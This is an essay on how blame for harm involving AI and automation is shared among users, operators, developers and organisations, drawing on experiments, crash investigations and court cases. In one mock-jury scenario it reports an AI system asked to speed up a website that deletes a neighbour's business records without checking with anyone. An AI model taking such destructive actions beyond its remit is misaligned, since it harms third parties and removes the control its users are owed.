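People who oversee a machine themselves may care more about whether they have a real choice. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people watch videos from a simulated delivery drone and deal with ten emergencies. A simulated AI allowed each person one, two, four or all six of the possible actions, and everyone could also reject all the options. The last emergency ended in a crash whatever they did. People allowed only one action felt less responsible than the others, but people with two felt about as responsible as people with six. Hardly anyone treated rejection as a real option, and participants used it in under 2 percent of decisions.

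The comparison with the override experiments is loose, because the car owner in the Norwegian story could have driven the car himself. But Faas and colleagues' result suggests a problem for the claims reviewer with ninety seconds per file, who can also either agree with the tool or overrule it. The reviewer might accept a full share of responsibility because overruling the tool is possible, even though there is no time to find out when to do it. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by leaving overseers with "pseudo-choices".

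### Adding the developer and the hospital board

In their fourth study, Carro and Lagnado told 160 people what the AI's developer had done. In one version, Brown ordered the hack, and the developer had discovered in testing that the system could suggest ways to attack banks but released it anyway to beat its competitors. Participants rated the developer at 78 for both cause and blame, far above the AI and not far below Brown, who got 86 for cause and 88 for blame. They also thought the developer was in the best position to foresee the harm.

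In the other version, Brown asked only for money, and the developer had not done adequate safety tests. Participants rated the developer and the AI about equally as causes. Brown's ratings were significantly lower than in the earlier study that left the developer out, while the AI's barely changed. Brown's were lower even though the new scenario added that he had left the AI running while he went grocery shopping, which might have counted against him.

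The second experiment in *In the loop, out of sync*, with 520 participants, compared well-designed and badly designed systems. A well-designed system had to respond to the considerations that the people in charge would treat as decisive, and its behaviour had to be traceable to someone who understood it. When the system did not meet this standard, participants held the hospital's IT staff, who had designed it, and the board, which had commissioned it, more responsible, but their ratings of the nurse in the triage story did not change. The increases were reliable but small. Design quality explained only about 2 percent of the variation in ratings of the IT staff and 3 percent for the board.

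The difference may come from duty. Brown had no particular obligation to the bank's customers, so the developer's negligence better explained the theft, but the nurse had a duty to the patient that a bad design did not remove. Neither experiment tested this, and other differences between the stories could also explain the results.

The number of contributors in a story also matters. In their fifth study, Carro and Lagnado described the AI to another 160 people as two components, a language model that planned the theft and a software tool that carried it out. Among those who read that Brown had asked only for money, his average rating as a cause was 25, compared with 51 in a different group that read about a single AI system. Brown did the same thing in both versions. If this result holds up, describing an AI product as a collection of parts from different suppliers could by itself make its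 user look less responsible.

### Ratings and shares

Suppose a participant thinks that an AI system and the company behind it each deserve 80 out of 100 for blame. She can record those ratings on separate scales, but if she has to divide 100 percent between the two, she will give each 50. If she then decides that the AI deserves 100, the company stays at 80 on its separate scale. Its share of the divided total, however, falls to about 44 percent, although her opinion of the company hasn't changed.

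Joo, in *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024), used both methods to test whether people blame a company less when its AI seems to have a mind. In the first study, 180 people read stories based on real events, including one in which an AI system put high-status people first for COVID-19 vaccines. Participants divided 100 percent of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. Those who thought the AI had more of a mind gave it a larger share and the company a smaller one.

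In the second study, 163 people rated each party's blame on a separate seven-point scale. Some read about an AI with a human personality, a tall 30-year-old man who liked hiking and had a dog. They blamed the AI more than participants who read about an ordinary program did, but they did not blame the company, the programmer or the government any less. In the third study, 101 people again divided 100 percent of the responsibility, and giving the AI a personality again reduced the company's share. The reduction was only just significant on a lenient one-sided test (p = 0.045), and participants still gave the company more responsibility than the AI.

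Joo's experiments are weak evidence that a humanlike AI makes people think better of the company that built it, because the company's share of the blame fell only when the shares had to add up to a fixed total, so that raising one party's share meant lowering another's.

The same problem affects some of the other results. Nyilasy and colleagues used sliders that divided responsibility, so a higher score for the employee could mean that participants thought worse of the employee or expected less of the AI. Avery's main scale has a further problem because its ends are labelled "definitely". A mark near zero could mean that the driver deserves nearly all the fault, or that the participant is sure the driver deserves more of it. Awad and Levine's separate ratings show that adding a human driver lowered the machine's rating, which a single divided scale could not have established.

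People can trade one party's blame against another's even when they rate each party on a separate scale. Brown's ratings fell when Carro and Lagnado added a developer, even though participants could rate everyone as highly as they liked. Meier and colleagues found in their third study that more blame for one agent went with less for the other. So the form of the question explains some of the disagreement between experiments, but people sometimes treat blame as a fixed quantity without being told to.

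The word a study uses for blame may matter less than the scale it uses. Avery asked 35 people about fault, blame, legal liability, proximate cause and several related ideas, and their answers were practically the same for each. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed modest differences.

Separate blame ratings for each party are better for predicting whether the public will want a regulator to act against a company, since people can want that without blaming the user less. Asking people to divide blame into shares is closer to how a court divides damages.

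### From one accident to many small harms

None of these experiments involves a diffuse harm. Most of the stories describe a single crash, death or theft, and participants always learn who was involved. The closest cases are the discriminatory lending in Nyilasy and colleagues' experiments and the vaccine story in Joo's, because both harms affected many people. But an audit had already traced the lending to a particular team, and Joo's participants read that the AI had decided the order of vaccination.

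The findings therefore apply best to someone who has already read an investigation of the insurers. If it shows that both the tool and the reviewers failed, the tool by wrongly flagging valid claims and the reviewers by approving the refusals, the reader will probably blame the reviewers somewhat more than the tool. The reviewers' power to overrule the tool should widen that difference. A paragraph about the ninety-second limit might remove much of it, as the explanation of handoffs did for Avery's judge. Information about the executives who set the limit would probably raise blame for the insurer, but the triage experiment suggests it might not reduce blame for the reviewers.

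The experiments are less useful for predicting false blame of AI, such as blame for the wrongful refusals that would have happened even without the tools. Awad and Levine's participants knew which driver had made the mistake, yet they rated a machine that had driven correctly about 19 out of 100 for blame and causation, and a human who had driven correctly about 21. People may avoid the bottom of a scale, so these ratings are not evidence of a particular prejudice against machines. The experiments also don't show how much blame an AI attracts when people don't know whether it contributed at all.

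These experiments also provide little evidence about whether people notice patterns. Avery's driving study comes closest, though it wasn't designed to test this. Each participant read sixteen reports of crashes, all involving cars from the same company and all following a handoff. When participants could choose between the driver and the company, they put nearly all the fault on the driver, even though so many similar crashes might have suggested a problem with the cars or the handoffs. Avery asked about one crash at a time, which may have discouraged participants from looking for a common cause. In a proper test, people would see a set of refusal letters together with the rise from 4 to 5 percent, then say how many of the refusals they would attribute to the tool.

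## How organisations place responsibility on the nearest person

In the experiments on shared blame, researchers chose what to tell participants about each party. After a real accident, much of the information comes from the organisation that ran the system. That organisation also decided beforehand what the person nearest the harm could see and do. It can therefore steer blame towards that person, sometimes without intending to.

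### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human operator of an automated system can end up protecting the machine instead, by absorbing the blame when it fails. Her two main cases are a nuclear accident and a plane crash.

In 1979 a relief valve jammed open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. This mistake made the accident much worse, and over a third of the reactor core melted. But no instrument showed them the water level directly, so they had inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. A clogged pipe had started the trouble, and managers had kept the reactor running through weeks of problems with that pipe.

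Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose, although a pilot must lower it to recover from a stall. The plane's angle to the airflow became so extreme that the computer treated its readings as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned, so the right action seemed to trigger it. Airbus had already begun replacing these sensors because of icing, but this plane still had the old ones. French investigators included the aircraft's feedback and the crew's training among the causes, but American news reports led with the pilots.

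Elish traces this partly to the rules. US regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, and an autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the autopilot has worked correctly by that standard, so only the pilot can be said to have failed.

Elish accepts that operators' actions contributed to both accidents and that automation has made flying much safer. She writes about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, rather than legal liability. She also gives a counterexample in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the *New York Times* ran a headline blaming a "computer mistake". Elish suggests two reasons why the technicians weren't blamed. The public heard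 about the accidents almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the technicians could have learned that something was wrong only from patients' complaints of pain. Her cases explain how a crumple zone can form, but she chose them as illustrations, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

### The Tempe crash

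On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was at the wheel to take over if necessary. Soon afterwards, the city's police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault, but did not rule out charges against Vasquez.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed the software not to brake in an emergency if braking could only make a crash less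 severe, and relied on the driver to act.

Vasquez had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up with one second left. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting and prevent the crash. It named her failure to monitor the road and the car as the probable cause.

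The NTSB also listed Uber's inadequate safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. It had also set Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. Its braking system avoided Herzberg in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

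Uber had reason to expect distracted drivers. A camera filmed each driver, and managers rarely checked the footage, but in less than a year they had found 18 drivers who broke the rule against using phones. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB cites consistent research that people are very poor at watching an automated system for failures and get worse as failures become rarer.

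In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor announced that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. Her letter gave no further explanation, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019), but in it she recommended that police look further into the driver's conduct (Insurance Journal, 2019). Her office, in another county, had taken the case because the local prosecutor's office had taken part in a safety campaign with Uber. Uber had by then settled with Herzberg's family (Meyer, 2019).

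Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Newsday (2023) reported that, according to her lawyers, the show was playing on the passenger seat and she had been looking at a work messaging program on another phone. They also argued that Uber should share the blame for sending her out alone. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. But after Uber removed the second crew member, she also had to record unusual events on a tablet. The NTSB found she was not using it just before the crash.

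*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in an Arizona law journal, questions whether anyone could reasonably respond instantly in such a situation, but Vasquez had a few seconds to act. She also had a clear view, working brakes and a rule against using her phone, so she deserves some of the blame and is not a pure example of a moral crumple zone. The more likely error is to blame Uber too little. After the crash, it put a second person back in each car, monitored drivers' attention in real time and left Volvo's braking on. Uber, unlike Vasquez, could have taken all three steps before the crash, although leaving the braking on would first have required engineering work on the radars.

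Criminal liability depends on legal tests that a safety investigation does not apply, so the NTSB's findings don't establish that prosecutors should have charged the company. The NTSB states that it does not assign fault or blame, so "probable cause" in its report does not mean "the party to blame". US law also bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages arising from the accident.

### Sign-offs, warnings, contracts and public statements

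An organisation can assign responsibility to someone before anything goes wrong by requiring them to approve automated decisions without giving them the time or authority to disagree. A claims reviewer with ninety seconds per file is in this position. A dispute over the American health insurer UnitedHealth raises the same issue.

*Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes a lawsuit that families of patients who had died filed against UnitedHealth in 2023. The families alleged that an algorithm called nH Predict had systematically denied necessary care that doctors had approved, and that UnitedHealth knew the tool had a 90 percent error rate and counted on fewer than 1 percent of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing. It maintains that nH Predict was only a clinical guide and that human reviewers made all coverage decisions. The case was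 still in progress in April 2026.

The error rate is an allegation. If it comes from denials that patients appealed, it may not apply to denials that weren't appealed, because patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. Both sides could also be partly right about the reviewers, since a person can make every decision and still follow the tool almost every time. To find out how much the reviewers used their own judgment, a court would need to know how often they departed from the tool's predictions and what happened to the reviewers when they did.

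Organisations also place responsibility on users by warning them to check what the system does. In 2015 Elon Musk said that Tesla's Autosteer was almost good enough for drivers to take their hands off the wheel, but that they must keep them on. Such a warning can be sound advice, but it also gives the company a defence after a crash. Juries may still assign the company part of the fault, as one in Florida did with Tesla in 2025.

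Google argued that users were responsible for checking the facts after AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, wrongly linked two German publishers to scams and shady business practices (The Decoder, *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). A Munich court rejected the argument. In its judgment of 28 May 2026 (LG München I, 2026), it treated the summaries as Google's own content and held the company directly liable for false statements in them. According to PPC Land (2026), the court reasoned that the summaries use their own wording, that they included claims that appeared in no source, and that victims would otherwise have no legal remedy.

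The ruling is an interim injunction from a regional court (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). Google said in June that it would appeal (Tech Times, 2026, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*). Whatever happens on appeal, the case shows a weakness in warnings. They address the reader, but the harm here fell on the publishers, who could not make every reader check. The lawyers who cited AI-invented cases, by contrast, could have checked those cases themselves.

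The number of summaries makes the problem worse. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, combines an error rate of about 10 percent with 5 trillion searches a year to get 16,000 wrong summaries every second. The estimate is too high because it assumes that every search produces a summary, but even a hundredth of it would be far more than the people described in the summaries could find and correct.

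Contract terms can leave losses with the customer. In October 2026, the bank JPMorgan Chase warned customers that they would bear any losses resulting from giving an AI agent their login details, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). The bank can defend this term more easily than the agent's developer could, because the bank neither built nor chose the agent. The customer did choose it, but may have little idea what it will do with the account. Under a European directive that member states must adopt by 9 December 2026, a company that developed a defective agent or sold it under its own brand will be liable if the agent injures someone, even if the company was not at fault. No contract clause can remove that liability. However, the directive does not cover lost money, which is the main risk of using a banking agent.

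Public statements matter most in the first days after an accident. After Three Mile Island, reporters relied on press releases from the plant's managers, the governor's office and the nuclear regulator. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". A later news agency story began with the operators' mistakes and mentioned the control room's poor design only at the end. The operators had made those mistakes, so the coverage misled readers mainly by what it left out. Other accusations are false, as when the British Post Office blamed branch managers for shortfalls that came from its own software.

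### Blaming the machine

Organisations can also try to avoid blame by claiming that their AI system made the decision. When Air Canada refused to honour a discount that its chatbot had promised a customer, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal ruled that the airline was as responsible for its chatbot as for its website.

UnitedHealth, by contrast, stresses in its defence that people made the decisions. An organisation could use both arguments with different audiences. An insurer might tell a regulator that a human approved every refusal and tell a claimant that the system had rejected the claim. If the insurer had set the system to flag twice as many claims as the vendor advised, its answer to the claimant would shift blame for its own choice onto the system. An employer that attributes layoffs to AI may be doing the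 same if it would have cut the jobs anyway.

Schneier argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. Otherwise a company could escape liability by replacing a human writer or doctor with software, and would have a reason to do so even if the software were worse. This rule seems right for a company's own chatbot, but it is harder to apply when the fault lies in a general-purpose model that the company bought and could not inspect.

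Killoran and Park agree that AI cannot be morally responsible, but they think organisations should study public anger at AI for clues about what failed. Confusion about how a system works suggests it needs better explanations. A complaint such as "I couldn't change what it decided" suggests people have lost control they should have. Moral outrage suggests the system has crossed a line the public cares about. Their opinion piece does not test whether these clues lead investigators to the right cause. Such clues would help little with the 10,000 extra insurance refusals, because most of the claimants do not know that a tool was involved.

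### Many hands, responsibility gaps and crumple zones

When the wrong person takes the blame for harm from AI, responsibility is often spread across a group rather than hopelessly unclear. This is known as the problem of many hands. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum used the Therac-25 as an example, because so many programmers and executives had worked on it that it was hard to identify the key individuals. There was no crumple zone in that case, since blame went to the manufacturer.

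The claim that there is a responsibility gap is stronger, because it means that nobody, alone or in a group, meets the conditions for blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias made the best-known argument for it in 2004.

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
2. The maker of an ordinary machine fixes how it will behave, so either the maker or an operator who misuses it can be responsible.
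3. A machine that learns can change its own rules while it operates, in ways that neither its maker nor its operator can predict.
4. So neither of them has enough control to be responsible for some of the things it does.

The conclusion that nobody is responsible also depends on the premise that the machine isn't. Most critics accept that premise and attack the first one. A person who cannot predict a particular action may still know that a certain kind of failure is likely. Uber could not have predicted how its software would classify Herzberg, but it expected the software to make mistakes, which is why it employed safety drivers. People also controlled the decision to put an unpredictable system on a public road. Killoran and Park make a similar point about aviation and medicines, where experts can rarely trace every step to a harm but can still hold people responsible for decisions about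 design and use. The philosopher Deborah Johnson has argued that responsibility gaps depend on how people choose to assign responsibility, and that no technology makes them inevitable.

Some gaps remain despite these replies. If a developer tests a system thoroughly and it fails in a way no careful expert would have expected, there may be nobody to blame. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and causes harm years after its owner has died. They suggest that courts could treat it like a ship. Under maritime law, a court can seize a ship and sell it to pay for the damage it caused, even when the owner is out of reach. A court could likewise seize the agent's money or shut down its software. That might compensate the victim, but it would not supply a person who deserves blame. The dead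 owner might still deserve some blame for releasing an agent that nobody could stop.

The insurance example would be a problem of many hands if the vendors slightly oversold their tools, the insurers tested them a little too lightly and a regulator asked too few questions. There would be a gap if all of them had taken proper care and the tools had still failed in a way nobody could have foreseen. If executives knowingly set an impossible time limit and the public blamed the reviewers, the reviewers would be a crumple zone. No-fault compensation can deal with a gap, but in the last case it would let the executives escape the blame they deserve.

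### When the nearest person should answer

Holding front-line workers responsible has advantages. They are often the last people who can prevent the harm, and they may notice things that nobody at head office could. Clear responsibility can also prevent confusion. On Flight 447, one pilot pushed his control stick forward while another pulled his back, and neither knew what the other was doing. Under the US rule, the pilot in command is both responsible for the aircraft and the "final authority", so the person who takes the blame also has the power to decide.

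The case for holding the nearest person responsible is much weaker when the organisation keeps the power to prevent the harm. Threatening to punish a reviewer does not give them time to read a file. Even where workers could do better, the threat of punishment improves their work only if someone checks it, and Uber had no record of anyone reviewing footage of Vasquez before the crash.

Real control requires information that could reveal an error, enough time to use it, and the authority to change the outcome without being penalised for disagreeing. The person must also be able to stay alert for a whole shift. Vasquez had the information, time and authority, but the job made it difficult to stay alert.

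People who are given less control do not necessarily hold others more responsible. In Faas and colleagues' drone experiment, participants with only one available action felt less responsible but did not hold the AI's developer more responsible. They also made better decisions than the other participants before the final crash, because the AI had always left the correct action available. So an organisation may have a good safety reason to restrict its overseers, but it should then stop presenting them as in charge.

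An insurer could measure how much control its reviewers have by slipping valid claims with false flags into their normal work. Suppose reviewers with ninety seconds overrule the tool on 20 out of 200 such claims, while similar reviewers with twenty minutes overrule it on 160 out of 200. The time limit, which the insurer set, would then account for about 140 of the first group's 180 mistakes. But a reviewer who had twenty minutes and still missed nearly all the false flags that colleagues caught would have little excuse.

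## How juries and courts divide fault

An insurer that tested its reviewers this way would learn how many mistakes its time limit causes. A claimant who goes to court has to prove what happened in her own case. If she succeeds, the court has to turn blame into sums of money that particular parties owe her.

### What a claimant has to prove

In English-speaking countries, most lawsuits over accidental harm are negligence claims, which fall under tort law, the law of civil wrongs. The claimant usually has to prove five things.

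1. The defendant had a duty to take care not to harm her in this way.
2. The defendant breached that duty by being less careful than a reasonable person would have been.
3. The breach in fact caused the harm.
4. The connection between the two was close enough for the law to count it, which usually means that harm of this kind was foreseeable.
5. She suffered damage that the law recognises, such as an injury or a financial loss.

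She has to prove each of these on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely to be true than not.

A wrongly refused claimant in the insurance example can avoid these problems by suing the insurer under the policy, because the insurer owes the money anyway. A negligence claim against the vendor of the screening tool would be much harder. The vendor has no contract with the claimant, and courts are reluctant to impose a duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss. Even if a court imposed one, the claimant would have to show that the tool more likely than not caused the refusal, and the chance that it did is only one in five.

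For the third element, courts usually apply the but-for test. California's courts instead ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The state's standard jury instruction defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would think contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. In most cases conduct doesn't count if the same harm would have happened without it, so the two tests usually lead to the same result. The results differ when two causes were each enough to produce the harm.

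Even under strict liability for defective products, a claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her harm, so strict liability doesn't help someone who can't show what caused the harm.

### Dividing the loss

Suppose a woman loses $100,000, and a jury assigns 10 percent of the fault to her, 30 percent to the company that deployed an AI system and 60 percent to the man who used it. Under comparative fault, the court deducts her share, so she can recover at most $90,000.

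How much she receives may depend on a second rule. Under proportionate liability, the company owes only its $30,000 share and the user owes only the remaining $60,000. If the user has no money, she gets $30,000. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full $90,000 from the company, which can then try to recover $60,000 from the user. She never gets more than $90,000 under either rule, but joint and several liability shifts the risk that the user can't pay from her to the company.

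In some American states, a small difference in a party's share of fault can greatly change what that party recovers or owes. Under contributory negligence, a claimant with even 1 percent of the fault gets nothing. Other states bar a claimant only if her share reaches about half. Some make a defendant jointly liable only above a certain percentage. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a Pennsylvania case in which the jury put 19 percent of the fault on an employee and 45 percent on the employer. The court added the two shares because employers are liable for their employees' negligence. The total of 64 percent crossed the state's 60 percent threshold, so the employer became liable for the whole award.

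These percentages divide fault among parties who did something wrong. A storm or an inherited illness gets no percentage, even if it contributed a great deal to the harm.

### Jurors who blame the AI system

A real verdict form has no place for jurors to assign fault to an AI system, because the system is not a legal person. Jurors may blame it anyway, and Nguyen and colleagues designed an experiment to find out where that blame goes.

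The mock jurors were 199 people in the United States, all with at least a bachelor's degree. They first learned a simplified legal test, under which an act counts as fault only if a careful person would not have done it, the harm would probably not have happened without it, and such harm was foreseeable. Each juror then judged two of four stories. In every story, the victim lost $100,000 and sued both the user of an AI system and the company that had developed and deployed it.

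- A fan cloned an influencer's voice with an AI tool and with several ordinary programs, and a scammer used one of the recordings to convince her husband that she had been kidnapped.
- A man with a kidney condition followed an AI system's diet plan, together with his friend's advice to fast, and ended up in hospital.
- An editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which memorised it and later reproduced long excerpts for strangers.
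- A restaurant owner asked an AI system to fix his slow website, and it deleted a neighbour's business records from the server they shared.

In the first phase, jurors divided 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the user, the company and the AI system. The researchers then told them that the system could not bear fault, and in the second phase they divided the fault again among the other three. In the third phase they learned a set of liability rules and gave final percentages while a calculator showed what each defendant would owe.

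Of the 190 jurors who passed the attention checks for both stories, 69 (36 percent) gave the AI system some fault in at least one. Jurors faulted the system most often in the stories about the leaked novel and the deleted records, where it had clearly contributed to the loss. Almost 40 percent of answers about those stories gave it some fault. In the diet story, the victim's doctor had testified that the AI's plan was safe, and medical tests showed that the fasting did the damage. Even so, 9.5 percent of answers gave the AI some fault, which looks like blame for a harm it did not cause.

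Jurors had different reasons for blaming the system. One gave it 65 percent of the blame for deleting the records without checking with anyone, and saw no reason to blame the company separately. Another gave it 35 percent but said it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it. Jurors who saw the AI systems they used in everyday life as more like minds were barely more likely to blame the AI systems in the stories.

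### Two ways to measure the leak

Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when blame shifts from the AI system to the user or the victim instead of the deployer. Measuring it requires deciding where the blame should have gone. They use two benchmarks, and one juror's answers about the leaked novel show how the two differ.

| | Author (victim) | Company (deployer) | Editor (user) | AI system |
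|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Benchmark 1: company absorbs the AI's share | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Benchmark 2: everyone's share grows in proportion | 11.8 | 47.1 | 41.2 | – |
| Second answer | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

Compared with the first benchmark, the author gained 15 points and the editor gained 10, so 25 points leaked. This is more than the 15 points the AI system started with because the juror also lowered the company's own share from 40 to 30.

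The second benchmark divides each of the three parties' shares by 0.85, because the shares originally totaled 85 points. This raises the total to 100 and keeps the shares in the same ratio. The author's share ended up 13.2 points above this benchmark and the editor's 3.8 points above, so about 17 points leaked. If the author's whole loss were $100,000, the most he could recover would fall from $90,000 under the first benchmark to $75,000 under the juror's second answer.

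Another juror started with the same four figures and ended with 12 for the author, 47 for the company and 41 for the editor. This is 8 points of leakage by the first measure and none by the second.

Jurors gave the AI system some fault in 97 of the 389 usable answers. Ignoring very small changes, blame leaked in 71 of the 97, or 73 percent, when measured against full absorption by the company. It went to the user alone in 31 answers, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. Measured against proportional rescaling, blame leaked in only 26 of 95 answers, or 27 percent. The other two answers had given the AI system all the fault, which left nothing to rescale. Both percentages count answers in which some blame leaked, not the amount of blame that leaked.

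More data could not show which measure is right, because the choice depends on who ought to answer for an AI system. One argument for full absorption, from Schneier, is that a company should not be able to escape liability by replacing staff with software. Another is that a company can insure against the harm and spread the cost among its customers. Nguyen and colleagues set out these arguments without endorsing the conclusion.

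The case for rescaling rests on how American courts usually treat a wrongdoer who can't pay. In a 1983 California case, one party at fault was insolvent and the other two had shares of 10 and 40 percent. The court raised those shares to 20 and 80 percent to cover the whole. But the insolvent party in such a case acted independently of the others, whereas the company in the experiment built the AI system and put it into service. That makes full absorption the better benchmark when a failing in the system contributed to the harm.

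It is a poor benchmark when the system did nothing wrong. A juror who blamed the AI in the diet story and then moved those points to the friend who recommended fasting was probably correcting a mistake, yet the first measure counts this as leakage. The 73 percent therefore includes some answers that improved. The study also had no comparison group that answered twice without hearing that the AI could bear no fault, so some jurors might have changed their figures anyway.

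The experiment is still good evidence that jurors do not reliably shift an AI system's blame to the company behind it when the system is removed from the verdict form. It can't show how jurors would divide fault between a vendor and an insurer, because one company was both in every story.

### When jurors know what their percentages will cost

In the third phase, few jurors who learned about a liability cliff adjusted their findings to get the victim paid. Of 258 answers from jurors who had learned a rule with a cliff, 10 crossed it. Of 131 answers from jurors who had learned only rules without cliffs, 3 crossed the same points. Averaged over the four rules, learning about a cliff raised the share of findings on the victim's side by 3.9 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

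None of the jurors who crossed the threshold acknowledged it or its effect on the victim's compensation. One juror lowered the victim's fault from 50 to 49 percent, just enough to preserve the claim, and repeated the earlier reasoning almost word for word. Another raised the company's share from 10 to 51 percent after assuming that the company had led the editor to believe the manuscript would be safe, although nothing in the story implied this.

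Real juries may adjust how they divide fault more. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Best and Donohue, which found that juries were less likely to assign victims more than half the fault in states where doing so would bar the claim. States also differ in other ways, so the rule may not explain the whole difference.

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI carelessly. A victim could then collect from the company even if the jury had moved some of the AI's blame to a user with no money. The proposal would not help in the 23 answers that moved blame only to the victim, because the court deducts the victim's share before deciding what each defendant owes. It could also leave a small developer paying for a loss that was mostly someone else's fault. From January 2027, Colorado courts will instead divide responsibility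 between developers and deployers according to how much each was at fault, in discrimination claims over important decisions that automated systems influenced.

### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through a T-junction at about 60 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

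McGee had settled with the victims before their claims against Tesla went to trial. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had let Autopilot run on roads it wasn't designed for, had done too little to keep drivers attentive and had exaggerated what the system could do. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. He was looking away from the road, and his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control.

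In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 percent of the fault to the driver, McGee, and 33 percent to Tesla. It valued the victims' losses at about $129 million. Florida uses proportionate liability in most negligence cases, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. Under joint and several liability, the victims could have sought the full $129 million from Tesla. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter and do not follow the division of fault. This brought Tesla's total to about $243 million.

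The division looks reasonable when judged by contribution, control, foresight and duty. McGee could have stopped the car if he had been watching the road. Tesla could foresee that some drivers would stop paying attention, and it decided where Autopilot would work. Participants in Avery's experiment assigned drivers nearly all the fault in handoff crashes, but they read only short reports, while this jury heard weeks of evidence about the company's choices. No jury divided fault between Uber and Vasquez after the Tempe crash, because Uber settled and the criminal case concerned only Vasquez.

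The jury had to divide fault for a single crash, in which the car was known and the physical cause of the harm was fairly clear. In the social media trials, the defendants dispute whether their products caused the harm at all.

### K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube

A young Californian woman, whom court papers call K.G.M., started using YouTube and Instagram as a child. She sued their owners, saying that the platforms' design made her use them compulsively and damaged her mental health. Her case was a bellwether, a test trial that helps the parties estimate what a large group of similar claims is worth. TikTok and Snap, which she had also sued, settled before the trial.

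The plaintiff's lawyers focused on design features such as endless scrolling and autoplaying videos, because US law largely protects platforms from liability for what other people post on them. Meta replied that she had serious difficulties at home and that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems.

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube were negligent and that their negligence was a substantial factor in the plaintiff's harm. It awarded $3 million in compensation, assigning 70 percent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 percent to YouTube, and added $3 million in punitive damages. The companies asked for a new trial, the judge refused, and the case went to appeal.

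The 70 and 30 percent figures divide responsibility between the two defendants and do not mean that the companies caused all of K.G.M.'s distress. A substantial factor need not be the main one, so the jury could accept that her home life had harmed her more than Instagram did and still reach the same verdict.

K.G.M.'s lawyers had to show how a diffuse harm had affected one person. A slight rise in depression across millions of teenagers has no single date or witness, but K.G.M. could tell the jury when she opened her accounts, how many hours she spent on them and how she felt. The companies' internal documents showed what they knew, and experts explained how the platforms' features might affect a child. The jury could also compare K.G.M. before and after she began using the platforms, but that comparison is weak because children change a great deal as they grow up, and nobody can observe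 how she would have developed without Instagram.

Before the next round of test trials, social media companies and the teenagers suing them argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. Jurors may blame the platforms for harm done by a parent if they don't hear this evidence, but if they do, they may treat a violent home as the whole explanation, even though a child already in distress could be easier for a platform to harm.

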